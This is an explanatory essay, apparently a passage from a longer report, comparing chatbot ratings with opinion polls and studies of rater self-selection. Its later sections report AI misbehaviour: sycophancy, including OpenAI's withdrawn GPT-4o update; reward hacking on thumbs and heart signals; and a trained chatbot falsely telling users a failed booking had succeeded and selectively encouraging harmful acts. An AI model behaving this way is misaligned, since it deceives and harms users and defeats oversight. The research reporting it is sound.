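| Quinnipiac | 19–23 March | 1,397 | More harm than good, 55% | More good than harm, 34% | Roser |
| Pew | 22–28 June | 3,488 | More concerned than excited, 52% | More excited than concerned, 9% | Roser |
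| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 | Developing too fast, 64% | Too slow, 8% | Labow |
| Ipsos | 9–13 October | 2,545 | Extremely bad for society, 17% | Extremely good, 2% | Roser |

The Ipsos row gives only the two most extreme answers. In Pew's June survey, 9% were mainly excited and another 37% chose the middle option, so far more than 9% did not have a mainly negative view.

In September, Quinnipiac University again asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. An Ipsos statement is closer to the subject of app ratings because it mentions products. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reports that 63% of American adults agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous".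 But the statement is about AI products in general, and someone may be nervous about most of them and still like the one on their phone.

Americans are also unusually negative about AI by international standards. In *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*, Chalfant (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which positive feelings about AI outweighed negative ones in 34 of 37 countries. In *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, Gault (2026) lists the exceptions as the United States, Egypt and Palestine. An app with 4.8 stars in all 37 countries would seem to match public opinion in most of them and contradict it in America, even if people everywhere decided whether to rate it in the same way. Agreement with a poll therefore does not prove that ratings are accurate.

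### Splitting the difference

An example shows how much of the contrast could have nothing to do with who rates. Suppose that 92% of ChatGPT's raters like the app, compared with 75% of all its users. Suppose also that 45% of users think AI does more good than harm, compared with 34% of all adults. The 34% is Quinnipiac's figure and the rest are invented. The 58 points between 92% and 34% then have three parts:

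- 92 − 75 = 17 points, because raters like the app more than users in general do;
- 75 − 45 = 30 points, because more users like the app than think well of AI;
- 45 − 34 = 11 points, because users think better of AI than the public does.

If the aim is to measure users' satisfaction, only the 17 points are an error. The other 41 points would remain even if every user rated the app honestly, but they are an error when someone presents the star rating as a measure of public opinion about AI.

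Non-users have no experience of the app, so nobody can compare their satisfaction with it to their view of AI. To separate these parts, a survey would have to ask users about both their satisfaction with the app and their view of AI, ask non-users about AI, and record which users had rated the app. None of the polls above did all of this, but together with surveys of users they give some idea of each part.

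### Who uses AI

About half of American adults could not have rated any chatbot from experience, and more than half could not have rated ChatGPT. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% used a chatbot in February 2026, up from 33% in 2024, when the question was slightly different.

The gap is shrinking, though survey estimates of its size differ. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of adults who had never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) surveyed 1,505 adults for Elon University in May 2026 and found that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week. That is far above Pew's February figure for any use at all, and it is hard to believe that use rose so much by May. The two surveys differ most on Google's Gemini, which 38% of Elon's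 respondents said they had used in the past week and 24% of Pew's said they had ever used. Some of Elon's respondents may have been thinking of the AI answers in Google's search results. People who know a chatbot only from search results have no reason to rate its app.

ChatGPT use varies greatly with age. In Pew's February survey, 57% of adults under 50 used it, compared with 28% of those aged 50 and over. Use also varied with education, at least until recently. In early 2025, Pew found that about half of graduates had used ChatGPT, compared with fewer than one in five adults with no education beyond high school. Rainie and Anderson found that use had since grown in every demographic group, with striking growth among people of colour. By then, half of adults without a job used a chatbot every week.

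OpenAI's records suggest that the gap between men and women in ChatGPT use has closed. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, analysed figures that the company derives from a million consumer requests a month. People with typically feminine first names sent 42.2% of requests in July 2024 and 51.8% in September 2026. The share from adults aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% to 30.6%, while the share from those aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%. Because these are shares of requests rather than people, those aged 65 and over make up more than 2.7% of users if they send fewer requests each than younger users.

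The gap in AI use between rich and poor countries is still growing by one measure. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who have used generative AI, based on data from Microsoft's own products. The share was about 70% in the United Arab Emirates and 48% in France. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) gives averages of 27.5% for developed countries and 15.4% for developing ones, a gap 1.5 points wider than in late 2025.

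Chatterji and colleagues' 2025 study of ChatGPT found that use grew faster in lower-income countries. This needn't conflict with Microsoft's estimates, even if we ignore the differences in dates and products. If use doubles from 5% to 10% in a poor country and rises from 20% to 26% in a rich one, it grows much faster in the poor country, but the gap widens from 15 to 16 percentage points.

### Whether users think better of AI

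Gallup's survey offers the broadest evidence that users and non-users have different opinions of AI. Gault reports that people who used AI more tended to trust it more, feel better about it and expect more good from it. Gallup could not tell whether using AI makes people more comfortable with it or whether people who already trust it are more willing to use it. Either way, an average app rating from users would be more favourable than one from everybody.

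The shortage of older people among ChatGPT's users is a poor explanation for why its ratings are so much more favourable than the polls. Younger Americans use chatbots most, but McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*, reports that they are also the most likely to expect harm from AI. In Pew's figures, 48% of adults under 30 thought that AI's effect on society would be negative, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over. On this question, at least, adding more older people would make the result less negative. Users may still be more favourable than non-users of the same age.

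### How satisfied users are

The fairest test of an app's rating is a survey asking its users whether they are satisfied. The next best evidence is users' reports of how chatbots affect them.

Gottfried and colleagues asked the second kind of question. Of all adults, 30% said that using chatbots helped their productivity, 5% that it hurt and 14% that it did neither, while the rest mostly didn't use them. As shares of the 49% who gave one of these answers, that is 61% helped, 10% hurt and 29% neither. For creativity, the same calculation gives 43% helped and 22% hurt. Users were more positive than negative on both, but much less uniformly than a score of 4.8 would suggest.

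The users Elon surveyed were similarly content. Rainie and Anderson report that 52% said AI had improved their motivation to learn new skills, and 5% said AI had worsened it. For critical thinking, the figures were 42% and 8%. Someone who notices no change in either may still think the app deserves five stars for answering a trivial question, so neither survey directly measures how far raters differ from other users.

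A survey by the polling company YouGov comes closer. Between March and July 2026, it asked people in the United Kingdom how satisfied they were with AI assistants they used or had used. According to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*, ChatGPT had a net score of 46.0, just behind Gemini's 46.5 and well behind Claude's 56.2.

A net score is usually the percentage satisfied minus the percentage dissatisfied. A score of 46 could mean that 73% were satisfied and 27% dissatisfied, or that 46% were satisfied and everyone else was neutral. At most 73% were satisfied, whereas at least nine in ten app-store ratings have four or five stars. We would expect this gap if satisfied people are more likely to leave ratings. But YouGov's respondents had signed up to take surveys, and they included former users and people who used ChatGPT only in a browser.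 The comparison therefore suggests that app-store ratings overstate satisfaction, but it doesn't give a reliable estimate of how much.

### Satisfied users who worry about AI

Elon's survey figures show that many satisfied users must also be worried about AI. 69% of adults expected AI to weaken bonds between people, and 35% had not used a chatbot in the past week. Even if all of these non-users shared the fear, another 34% of adults must have held it among the 65% who had used one. At least 52% of weekly users therefore expected AI to weaken human bonds. The true share is probably higher, since it is unlikely that every non-user agreed.

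Pew's figures allow the same calculation for the pace of development. Even if every non-user thought AI was advancing too quickly, users would still account for 12 of the 63 points. At least about a quarter of users must therefore think so too, which means this view is not limited to people who have never tried a chatbot.

British opinion is similar. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found worries about privacy and trust among the public, half of whom used AI every week.

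Poll respondents also distinguish between AI's effects on their own lives and on society. In Pew's February survey, 40% expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, but only 31% expected a negative effect on them personally. Gallup found a similar difference elsewhere. Chalfant reports that in 25 countries most adults who had heard of AI thought it would improve their daily lives, but in only 18 did most think it would be good for their country. Star ratings mainly concern the rater's own experience, so they would tend to be more favourable than opinions about AI's effect on society, even if the same people gave both.

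Distrust of AI companies doesn't necessarily lower their apps' ratings. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. But a person can distrust OpenAI's leaders and still rate its chatbot highly because it explains tax rules well. Some people do use ratings to express distrust, and thousands left one-star reviews in protest after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon.

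Roser notes that twice as many Americans were mainly concerned about AI as mainly excited in 2021, and more than five times as many in 2026, though Pew had changed the wording slightly. Over much the same period, chatbots went from obscurity to use by half of adults. Something else must therefore have outweighed any improvement in opinion that came from using AI. If people use chatbots because they are useful, but worry about AI's effects on jobs, privacy or human survival, then growing use and worsening opinion are not the paradox TechSpot describes. Either way, a steady or rising star rating is no evidence that public opinion of AI is improving.

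### People affected by AI that others use

Some people are affected by an AI system without using it. Suppose a warehouse company buys software that ranks job applications. Daniel applies, the software ranks him near the bottom, and no human reads his application. The recruiters who use the software may rate it highly because it saves them hours. If Daniel has a complaint, he has no app to rate and may not know that AI was involved.

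Patients can also be affected by an AI system they can't rate. When a hospital uses AI to decide which scans a doctor should read first, the doctor and the hospital are the customers, and a patient whose scan was read too late can't rate the system. At most, the patient can review the hospital, and the review would appear to be a complaint about waiting times.

This part of the coverage gap would remain even if every adult used ChatGPT. Daniel may use it daily, but his rating of it provides no information about the ranking software. An app's ratings come from people who chose that app, whereas many people encounter AI through a system that an employer, bank or government office chose for them.

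People don't always know when they are dealing with AI. Gottfried and colleagues asked adults whether they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and 10% weren't sure. If people can be unsure about text on their own screens, they are even less likely to notice software that an employer or hospital runs out of sight.

Users' interests can also conflict with those of the people they affect. A fraudster might give five stars to a chatbot that writes convincing emails, while the people he cheats would have no app to rate. This matters when comparing ratings with polls, because much of the public's concern is about what other people will do with AI. When Quinnipiac asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

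A random sample of adults includes patients, fraud victims and rejected applicants in roughly their true proportions. A general question, such as whether AI is developing too fast, won't identify their particular complaints, but the results will include their answers.

### Users who leave

People who try a chatbot and dislike it often stop using it, which makes the remaining users look more satisfied. In Elon's survey, 51% of users said they had completely stopped using a particular bot because it performed poorly or inaccurately.

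In YouGov's British data, ChatGPT's net satisfaction score was 63.7 points higher among current users than among former ones, and the gaps for the chatbots DeepSeek and Grok were almost as large. TechRadar doesn't give the number of former users. If they made up a quarter of the people who rated ChatGPT in the survey, its overall score of 46 would mean scores of about 62 among current users and −2 among former ones. A survey of current users alone would then overstate satisfaction among everyone who had tried ChatGPT by 16 points. Some people leave for reasons unrelated to quality, such as a new job or a cheaper subscription elsewhere, but such a large gap suggests that many were unhappy.

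An app's average rating doesn't necessarily fall when users leave, because any ratings they gave earlier can stay on record. OpenAI's usage data leave out people who have deleted their accounts, as Rijo notes, so the data describe only those who kept their accounts.

If one group gets worse service than another, its members are likely to leave faster. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) worked out the consequences in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. In their model, the number of users in each group changes as follows:

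users next month = users this month × share who stay + newcomers.

Suppose 100 people from each of two groups start using a chatbot every month. The chatbot serves the first group well, and 90% of its users stay each month, compared with only 50% in the second group. The number of users eventually settles at 100 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,000 in the first group and 100 / (1 − 0.5) = 200 in the second. The badly served group makes up half of the newcomers but only a sixth of the users. If 90% of the first group and 50% of the second are satisfied, satisfaction among current users is 83%, compared with 70% if both groups counted equally.

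If the company then improves the chatbot for its average current user, it will mostly help the first group, and more of the second group will leave. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that this can happen even when a system serves both groups equally well at the start. Their result is mathematical and assumes that people leave when the service is bad. Employees who must use their company's chatbot can't leave, so their complaints would stay in the data.

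Some evidence suggests that chatbots have served certain groups worse. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three language models factual questions along with short invented biographies of the user. The models tended to answer less accurately when the biography described someone with less education or weaker English. Companies have since replaced those models, and real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography, so the size of any difference in today's chatbots is uncertain.

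Worse answers don't always drive people away. A person who can't tell that an answer is wrong may be happy with it, keep using the chatbot and give it five stars. The rating would then accurately reflect that user's satisfaction, and the group that got the worst answers would not appear dissatisfied in the app's score or in a survey of its users.

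## How feedback on AI replies differs from product reviews

Research on product reviews is mostly about who rates. The people who rate AI replies may also be unrepresentative, but in addition, users often can't tell whether a reply was correct or good for them. Even a representative group may therefore rate how pleasant a reply was when the company wants to know whether it was accurate.

Suppose a chatbot answers 1,000 factual questions and gets 800 right. Users notice half of the 200 mistakes and are satisfied with every answer that looks right to them. If users rated every answer, 90% of the ratings would be thumbs-up, although only 80% of the answers were correct. If satisfied users were twice as likely to rate as dissatisfied ones, the thumbs-up share would rise to about 95%, 15 points above the chatbot's accuracy. About 5 of those points come from who rated, and a representative sample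 of users would remove them. The other 10 would remain because they come from mistakes that users missed.

The 10 points are an error only when someone treats the figure as a measure of accuracy instead of satisfaction.

### Rating a reply before knowing the result

Most people who review a kettle have already used it, but chatbot users can rate a reply as soon as it appears, before they have filed the tax return or sent the message that the chatbot drafted. Some ordinary reviews are also written without knowing the outcome, since a patient who reviews a doctor may never learn whether the diagnosis was right. But people ask chatbots so many questions they can't answer themselves that this problem is likely to be common in ratings of AI replies.

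A thumbs-up or thumbs-down may not reflect the quality of the reply it is attached to. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) examined feedback on the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often skipped a reply that asked them to clarify something, then clicked thumbs-up on the concrete answer that followed. They also tended to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when replies are full of thanks and good wishes. An analyst who took each rating literally would therefore underrate clarifying questions and overrate goodbyes. A restaurant review can also mix up the food and the service, but it is meant to cover the whole visit.

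### Conversations that users later regret

*Who's in Charge?*, the study of Claude conversations published in January 2026, provides some evidence on how ratings relate to what happens later. The study looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's unfounded belief that the government is spying on them. It might call a user's partner "toxic" and tell the user to leave, replacing the user's own judgement of the relationship. Or it might write romantic messages that the user sends unchanged.

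The researchers sampled more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the risk in each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than rated conversations overall. This held across subject areas.

Some conversations also showed signs that the harm had actually happened, such as a user saying they regretted sending a message Claude had written. Ratings of these conversations were lower for two of the three kinds of harm.

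| What was distorted | Thumbs-up share where there was a risk | Thumbs-up share where there were signs of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | Above average | Well below average |

Conversations that distort users' beliefs are the clearest example of ratings that miss a harm even when they come from the people affected. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the chatbot revealed the truth, and so has no reason to click thumbs-down. Adding more such users to the sample, or weighting them correctly, wouldn't change their ratings.

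The low ratings for value judgements and actions are less surprising than they look because, as *Who's in Charge?* explains, the signs of harm often included expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The study also compared different conversations instead of asking users to rate the same conversation twice, so it shows that some users come to regret the kind of conversation that others rate highly, but not how often people change their minds.

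Self-selection among raters could also explain part of the pattern. In its summary of the study, Anthropic warns that people who give feedback may not be representative of Claude's users, and that very good and very bad conversations are probably over-represented. Perhaps users who felt vindicated by Claude clicked thumbs-up, while those who felt uneasy left without rating. The researchers add that each rating covered a whole conversation, and that they couldn't know how users would have rated a more cautious reply. More than 95% of the AI model's grades were within one level of a human's, but a one-level error can still confuse mild cases with moderate ones, which matters because the comparison counted only moderate and severe cases.

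### Experiments on agreeable replies

Experiments can separate the two faults better, because researchers decide who sees which chatbot and ask everyone to rate it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used instructions to make the same AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, more or less sycophantic. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement while remaining respectful. Another was told to be mildly agreeable, a third to be strongly agreeable, and a fourth had no special instructions.

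In the first test, a simulated user asked the four versions factual questions and repeatedly pushed for a different answer. The objective version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the version without instructions, 45% for the mildly agreeable one and 9% for the strongly agreeable one. On a separate test without pressure, all four were about equally accurate.

Naveed and Fain then recruited 200 people through Prolific and randomly assigned each to one version. The participants discussed three policy questions with it, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, and rated it on five-point scales. The objective version had lower average ratings than the version without instructions for satisfaction (3.76 against 4.41) and trust (3.73 against 4.26). It also rated lower for respect than the strongly agreeable version (3.66 against 4.47).

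The researchers asked everyone for ratings, so the gap can't come from satisfied users being more likely to give them. People who signed up for Prolific may differ from the public, but random assignment should have spread any differences evenly across the four versions.

These ratings don't show that people preferred wrong answers, because they rated discussions of policy, while the accuracy figures came from a separate test. The instructions also changed the chatbot's tone, and it is reasonable to rate an assistant lower for seeming disrespectful. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions to improve emails they had written. The final emails were of about the same quality in every group, so the objective version was not detectably more useful for that task.

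Other experiments have found that people like agreement. In the two reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic replies 9% higher in quality than other replies and were 13% more likely to say they would use the AI model again. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most want to continue talking to the sycophantic one. Those people were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than people who chose another chatbot to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A thumbs-up from them would honestly reflect that they felt understood, but it would be a poor measure of the quality of the advice.

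More flattery does not always win more approval, however. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) if anything disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the standard version. They also asked for GPT-5.2 more often than the older GPT-4o, by 5.6 percentage points, but the researchers did not think greater sycophancy explained this preference. Naveed and Fain likewise found that making their chatbot more agreeable than it was without instructions did not significantly raise its ratings.

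These results are compatible if people dislike a blunt chatbot but are content with an ordinary one, which is already fairly agreeable. In Naveed and Fain's tests, the version without instructions sided with the user's stated view 72–80% of the time, whereas a neutral one would have done so about half the time. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* suggests that companies may already have adjusted their chatbots to the level of sycophancy users prefer. If so, user ratings would give a company little reason to add or remove flattery.

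### A product that varies and changes

Reviews of a particular model of kettle all concern much the same product, but a chatbot can change while keeping its name. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, in about a year. It did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes had said too little. Users who clicked thumbs-up in March and thumbs-down in late April may have been rating two noticeably different systems without knowing it.

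Two people can also get different systems on the same day. When Meta tested a new model for its AI characters, it typically gave the new version to a random tenth of traffic and kept another tenth on the current version for comparison. It deployed eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025. ChatGPT's replies can depend on what it has stored from a user's earlier conversations and on the user's written instructions. An average rating therefore covers many variants, and outsiders usually don't know how many people rated each one.

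A change in the chatbot can also change which conversations people rate. In the data for *Who's in Charge?*, the proportion of rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The researchers suggest that better models may be part of the reason. If a chatbot makes fewer basic mistakes, fewer people click thumbs-down to report them, and personal conversations become a larger share of the feedback.

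Suppose a company receives 900 ratings a day about coding and 100 about relationships. If the chatbot gets better at coding and the 900 fall to 400, relationships go from 10% of the ratings to 20%, although no more people are discussing them. This can't fully explain the rise in the Claude data, because the proportion of risky conversations also rose within the highest-risk subjects. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot, its users or the people giving feedback had changed most.

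### What companies can learn from unrated conversations

Researchers who study product reviews have found it hard to learn what customers who don't leave reviews think. Dellarocas and Wood used a statistical model to infer the views of eBay buyers who left no feedback, and Hu and colleagues had students review a CD they hadn't chosen. A company that runs a chatbot has a large advantage because it may hold the text of conversations that nobody rated.

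*Reading Between the Lines* shows how a company might use users' prompts as feedback. The researchers measured the sentiment in what 372 users of the coding assistant Cider Chat typed over nine weeks, in about 6,300 conversations. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in only 2% of these conversations, but almost every conversation contains a prompt to analyse. Users were more likely to express negative sentiment than positive, and the most negative messages included remarks like "this doesn't work, fix it now!!!!"

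People are also selective in what they type. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports on hand-labelled reactions in two public collections of chatbot conversations. Negative feedback was frequent in users' later messages, and positive feedback was rare. That makes sense if people mainly comment on a reply to get a better one, and stop typing when they have what they need. Counting typed reactions would therefore probably underestimate satisfaction, while counting hearts might overestimate it.

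Behaviour can be harder to interpret than words. Nie and colleagues treated a user continuing the conversation within ten minutes as a sign that the reply was engaging and satisfactory. That would often be true, but people also continue because the first answer was wrong, and a perfect answer would count as a failure if the user then left.

Unrated conversations are most useful for showing how raters differ from other users. *Who's in Charge?* also analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, whether or not anyone had rated them. About 1 in 1,300 carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. A company with both rated and unrated conversations can check whether the rated ones are longer, more personal or more troubled and, if so, stop treating them as typical.

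The logs help much less with what users themselves don't know. If Claude drafts a message that ends a friendship, the user may never return to say so. *Who's in Charge?* therefore treats its counts of actual harm as a probable lower bound. Reading every conversation would include the users who don't leave ratings, but it would not reveal most of what happened after people closed the chat.

### Ratings that train the chatbot

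AI companies can use ratings directly to train a model, whereas a kettle maker who reads bad reviews must still decide what to change. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. If one of these signals comes from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the model will tend to produce more of whatever attracts a thumbs-up, even when it doesn't make the replies better. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its score in a way its designers did not intend.

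Training a chatbot on thumbs ratings makes its later ratings harder to interpret. If the thumbs-up share rises, the replies may have improved, or the chatbot may only have become better at getting a thumbs-up. Product ratings have a similar problem when app developers ask for stars just after a user's success, but that changes when people rate, whereas training changes the product they are rating.

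### OpenAI's update of April 2025

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy shows how this can happen. The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, stored memories about users and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI then tested the combined update. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. It also ran A/B tests, which compare two versions by giving them to different groups of users. These tests tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies and how people used ChatGPT. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. However, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour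 felt slightly off. They were mostly worried about its tone and style, and did not explicitly mention sycophancy.

OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring early use and user feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. It changed the model's standing instructions late that day and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI has since said that the model was flattering people, validating doubts, fuelling anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

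OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. In a longer account on 2 May, it said the combined changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. OpenAI also blamed its own testing and its decision to overrule the testers.

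OpenAI did not blame demographic skew in either statement. In the first, it said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users from every culture, and that it was exploring broader, more democratic ways to collect feedback. But it presented these points as reasons to give users more control, not as causes of the failure. The usage data include people who never click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and OpenAI counted the A/B tests as favourable overall, which also makes it less likely that unrepresentative raters were the main problem.

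Still, this is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company did not say how much each change contributed. The thumbs signal may have played only a small part. OpenAI was also monitoring feedback, among other things, when it recognised the problem. A measure may help reveal a fault among hundreds of millions of users even if it failed to do so in a small test.

OpenAI's remedies included plans to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before each release. Both address what the ratings measure. The company also considered an early test phase for users who opt in, which would bring in more opinions but from another self-selected group.

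### Meta's experiment with hearts

Meta measured more directly how training on user reactions affects a chatbot. Han and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a reply from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. Few replies get one, so they raised the share with hearts to 10% of the million training examples.

The researchers first checked the predictions against ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested on users, none of which had been directly trained to attract hearts. For each version, they calculated the average predicted score on the same 10,000 prompts and compared it with the change in hearts during the live test. The correlation was 0.95, so the predictions were a very good guide to which versions would get more hearts.

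Reactions from a tiny share of messages contained a stable enough pattern to predict how other users would react to a new version, which is a point in favour of self-selected feedback. But the correlation shows only that the model predicted hearts well. Han and colleagues also found that it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a high score was little evidence that a reply was true.

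Next, the researchers trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to predicted hearts, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In all three, the reward for helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and the reward for safety 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned users to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each one.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
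|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in the two versions trained on hearts. One reason may be that people rarely send a heart to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the prediction model sometimes gave low scores to correct refusals.

The 28% rise is from a very low starting point, from 1,000 hearts per million replies to about 1,280. The smaller rise is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 19%. Even that interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person can send many. The chatbot's behavior changed much more broadly than the rise in hearts suggests. Its tone became generally more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

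Users often sent hearts when signing off, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The model version with the highest weight on hearts began ending conversations unnecessarily, sometimes saying goodbye in every reply to a user whose messages made no sense.

Hearts were concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, so a more representative sample of raters might have reduced the emphasis on companionship. It would not have prevented the problem, because if all users sent hearts for warmth and seldom for a correct refusal, training on their hearts would still reward warmth and penalise refusals.

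Part of the 16% helpfulness loss could reflect a disagreement between experts and users about what is helpful. The helpfulness score came from a model trained on the preferences of expert annotators, who judge replies according to written guidelines. Han and colleagues argue that annotators' priorities can differ from those of ordinary users, which is why they used hearts. The repeated goodbyes are harder to defend in this way.

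Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, concluded that models predicting thumbs and similar reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward in this kind of training. Besides the preference for goodbyes, they found that the ratio of positive to negative feedback varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and making images. A model could therefore predict thumbs partly from the type of conversation rather than the quality of the reply. They still used predicted thumbs as one of several scores for choosing good training examples, because this was less likely to train the chatbot to exploit the signal's weaknesses.

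### Training on simulated users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested the possible effects of stronger pressure by training small AI models on feedback from simulated users, whose messages and ratings came from other AI models. In one test, the chatbot tried to make a booking and received an error message that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. After training, it often told users the booking had succeeded.

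No choice of raters would fix this, because none of the users could see the error. They gave a good rating to what looked like a successful booking and would have learned that it had failed only when they arrived at the restaurant.

In another test, users wanted encouragement to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, but only 2% of them rewarded the chatbot for giving it. The chatbot had notes on each user's history and character, and it learned to encourage that 2% while giving the others sensible advice. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 20 of these vulnerable users, but they would click thumbs-up, so even a perfectly representative sample of ratings would not reveal the problem.

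Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often failed to detect these changes. Using another AI model to remove harmful examples from the training data helped in some cases. But in the booking test, the chatbot stopped falsely confirming bookings and began discouraging people from making them.

Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they acknowledge that real users would not always rate this way. The experiments show that training on feedback can produce targeted manipulation, but they do not measure how often this happens in commercial chatbots.

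Companies can also use human preferences less directly, through preference models that score replies during training. *Who's in Charge?* tested one of Anthropic's preference models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, on 360 invented prompts likely to produce disempowering replies. Choosing the highest-scoring of up to 32 replies to each prompt neither substantially increased nor reduced the share of disempowering replies. The model did not have the strong preference for such replies that one might expect from raw thumbs ratings, but it did not reliably discourage them either.

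### Written corrections

The strongest argument for user feedback is about comments that explain what is wrong with a reply. An earlier paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, concluded that such feedback is a noisy signal to learn from. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) argue that the comments are useful and that the usual way of evaluating them hides this.

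The researchers first took good answers to 500 difficult questions and had an AI model insert errors. In one example, the model removed the condition that limited a database command to inactive accounts, so the command would delete every account. They then asked a larger and a smaller AI model to improve each answer, with and without a simulated user comment about the error. They repeated this with 1,000 real comments from public chatbot conversations.

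| Answers | Model | Problem fixed without the comment | Problem fixed with the comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted errors | Larger | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Inserted errors | Smaller | 42.7% | 77.9% |
| Real conversations | Larger | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations | Smaller | 26% | 53% |

Comments helped both models, especially the smaller one. Yet when a strong AI judge compared improved answers written with and without the comment in real conversations, it more often preferred those written without it. In cases where only the answer written with the comment fixed the problem, the judge chose that answer just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one. An AI company that relied on such a judge could wrongly conclude that user comments were worthless.

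The results for inserted errors are more reliable than those for real conversations. An AI model labeled each problem as fixed or not, and its labels agreed with human ones more closely for inserted errors (Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement) than for real comments (0.24). The test for real conversations also favored a model that had been given the user's comment, because it checked whether the new answer dealt with that comment, which might itself be mistaken.

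Some comments reflect personal taste. Don-Yehiya and colleagues estimated that only about 48% of the real comments should apply to everyone asking the same question. A user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan is stating a preference rather than correcting an error. Treating such comments as general corrections would give more weight to the tastes of the people who write them.

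Whether the commenter is typical matters much less when the feedback points out an error. A user who points out that a command would delete every account has found a real fault, even if no similar user ever gives feedback. The number of such corrections is still a poor measure of how often a chatbot is wrong, because it leaves out errors that users don't notice or don't report.

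## Correcting self-selected ratings by weighting and modelling

A company that knows which users its ratings under-represent can give those users' ratings more weight. The common weighting methods all assume that raters resemble the non-raters who share their recorded characteristics, such as age or country. That assumption fails when ratings are missing not at random, that is, when a person's chance of giving a rating depends on what the rating would be. Weighting can then leave most of the error uncorrected.

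### Post-stratification

The simplest method is post-stratification, which replaces each group's share of the raters with its share of the target population. An analyst divides the population into groups, called cells, and calculates

corrected average = Σ (Nⱼ/N) × ȳⱼ.

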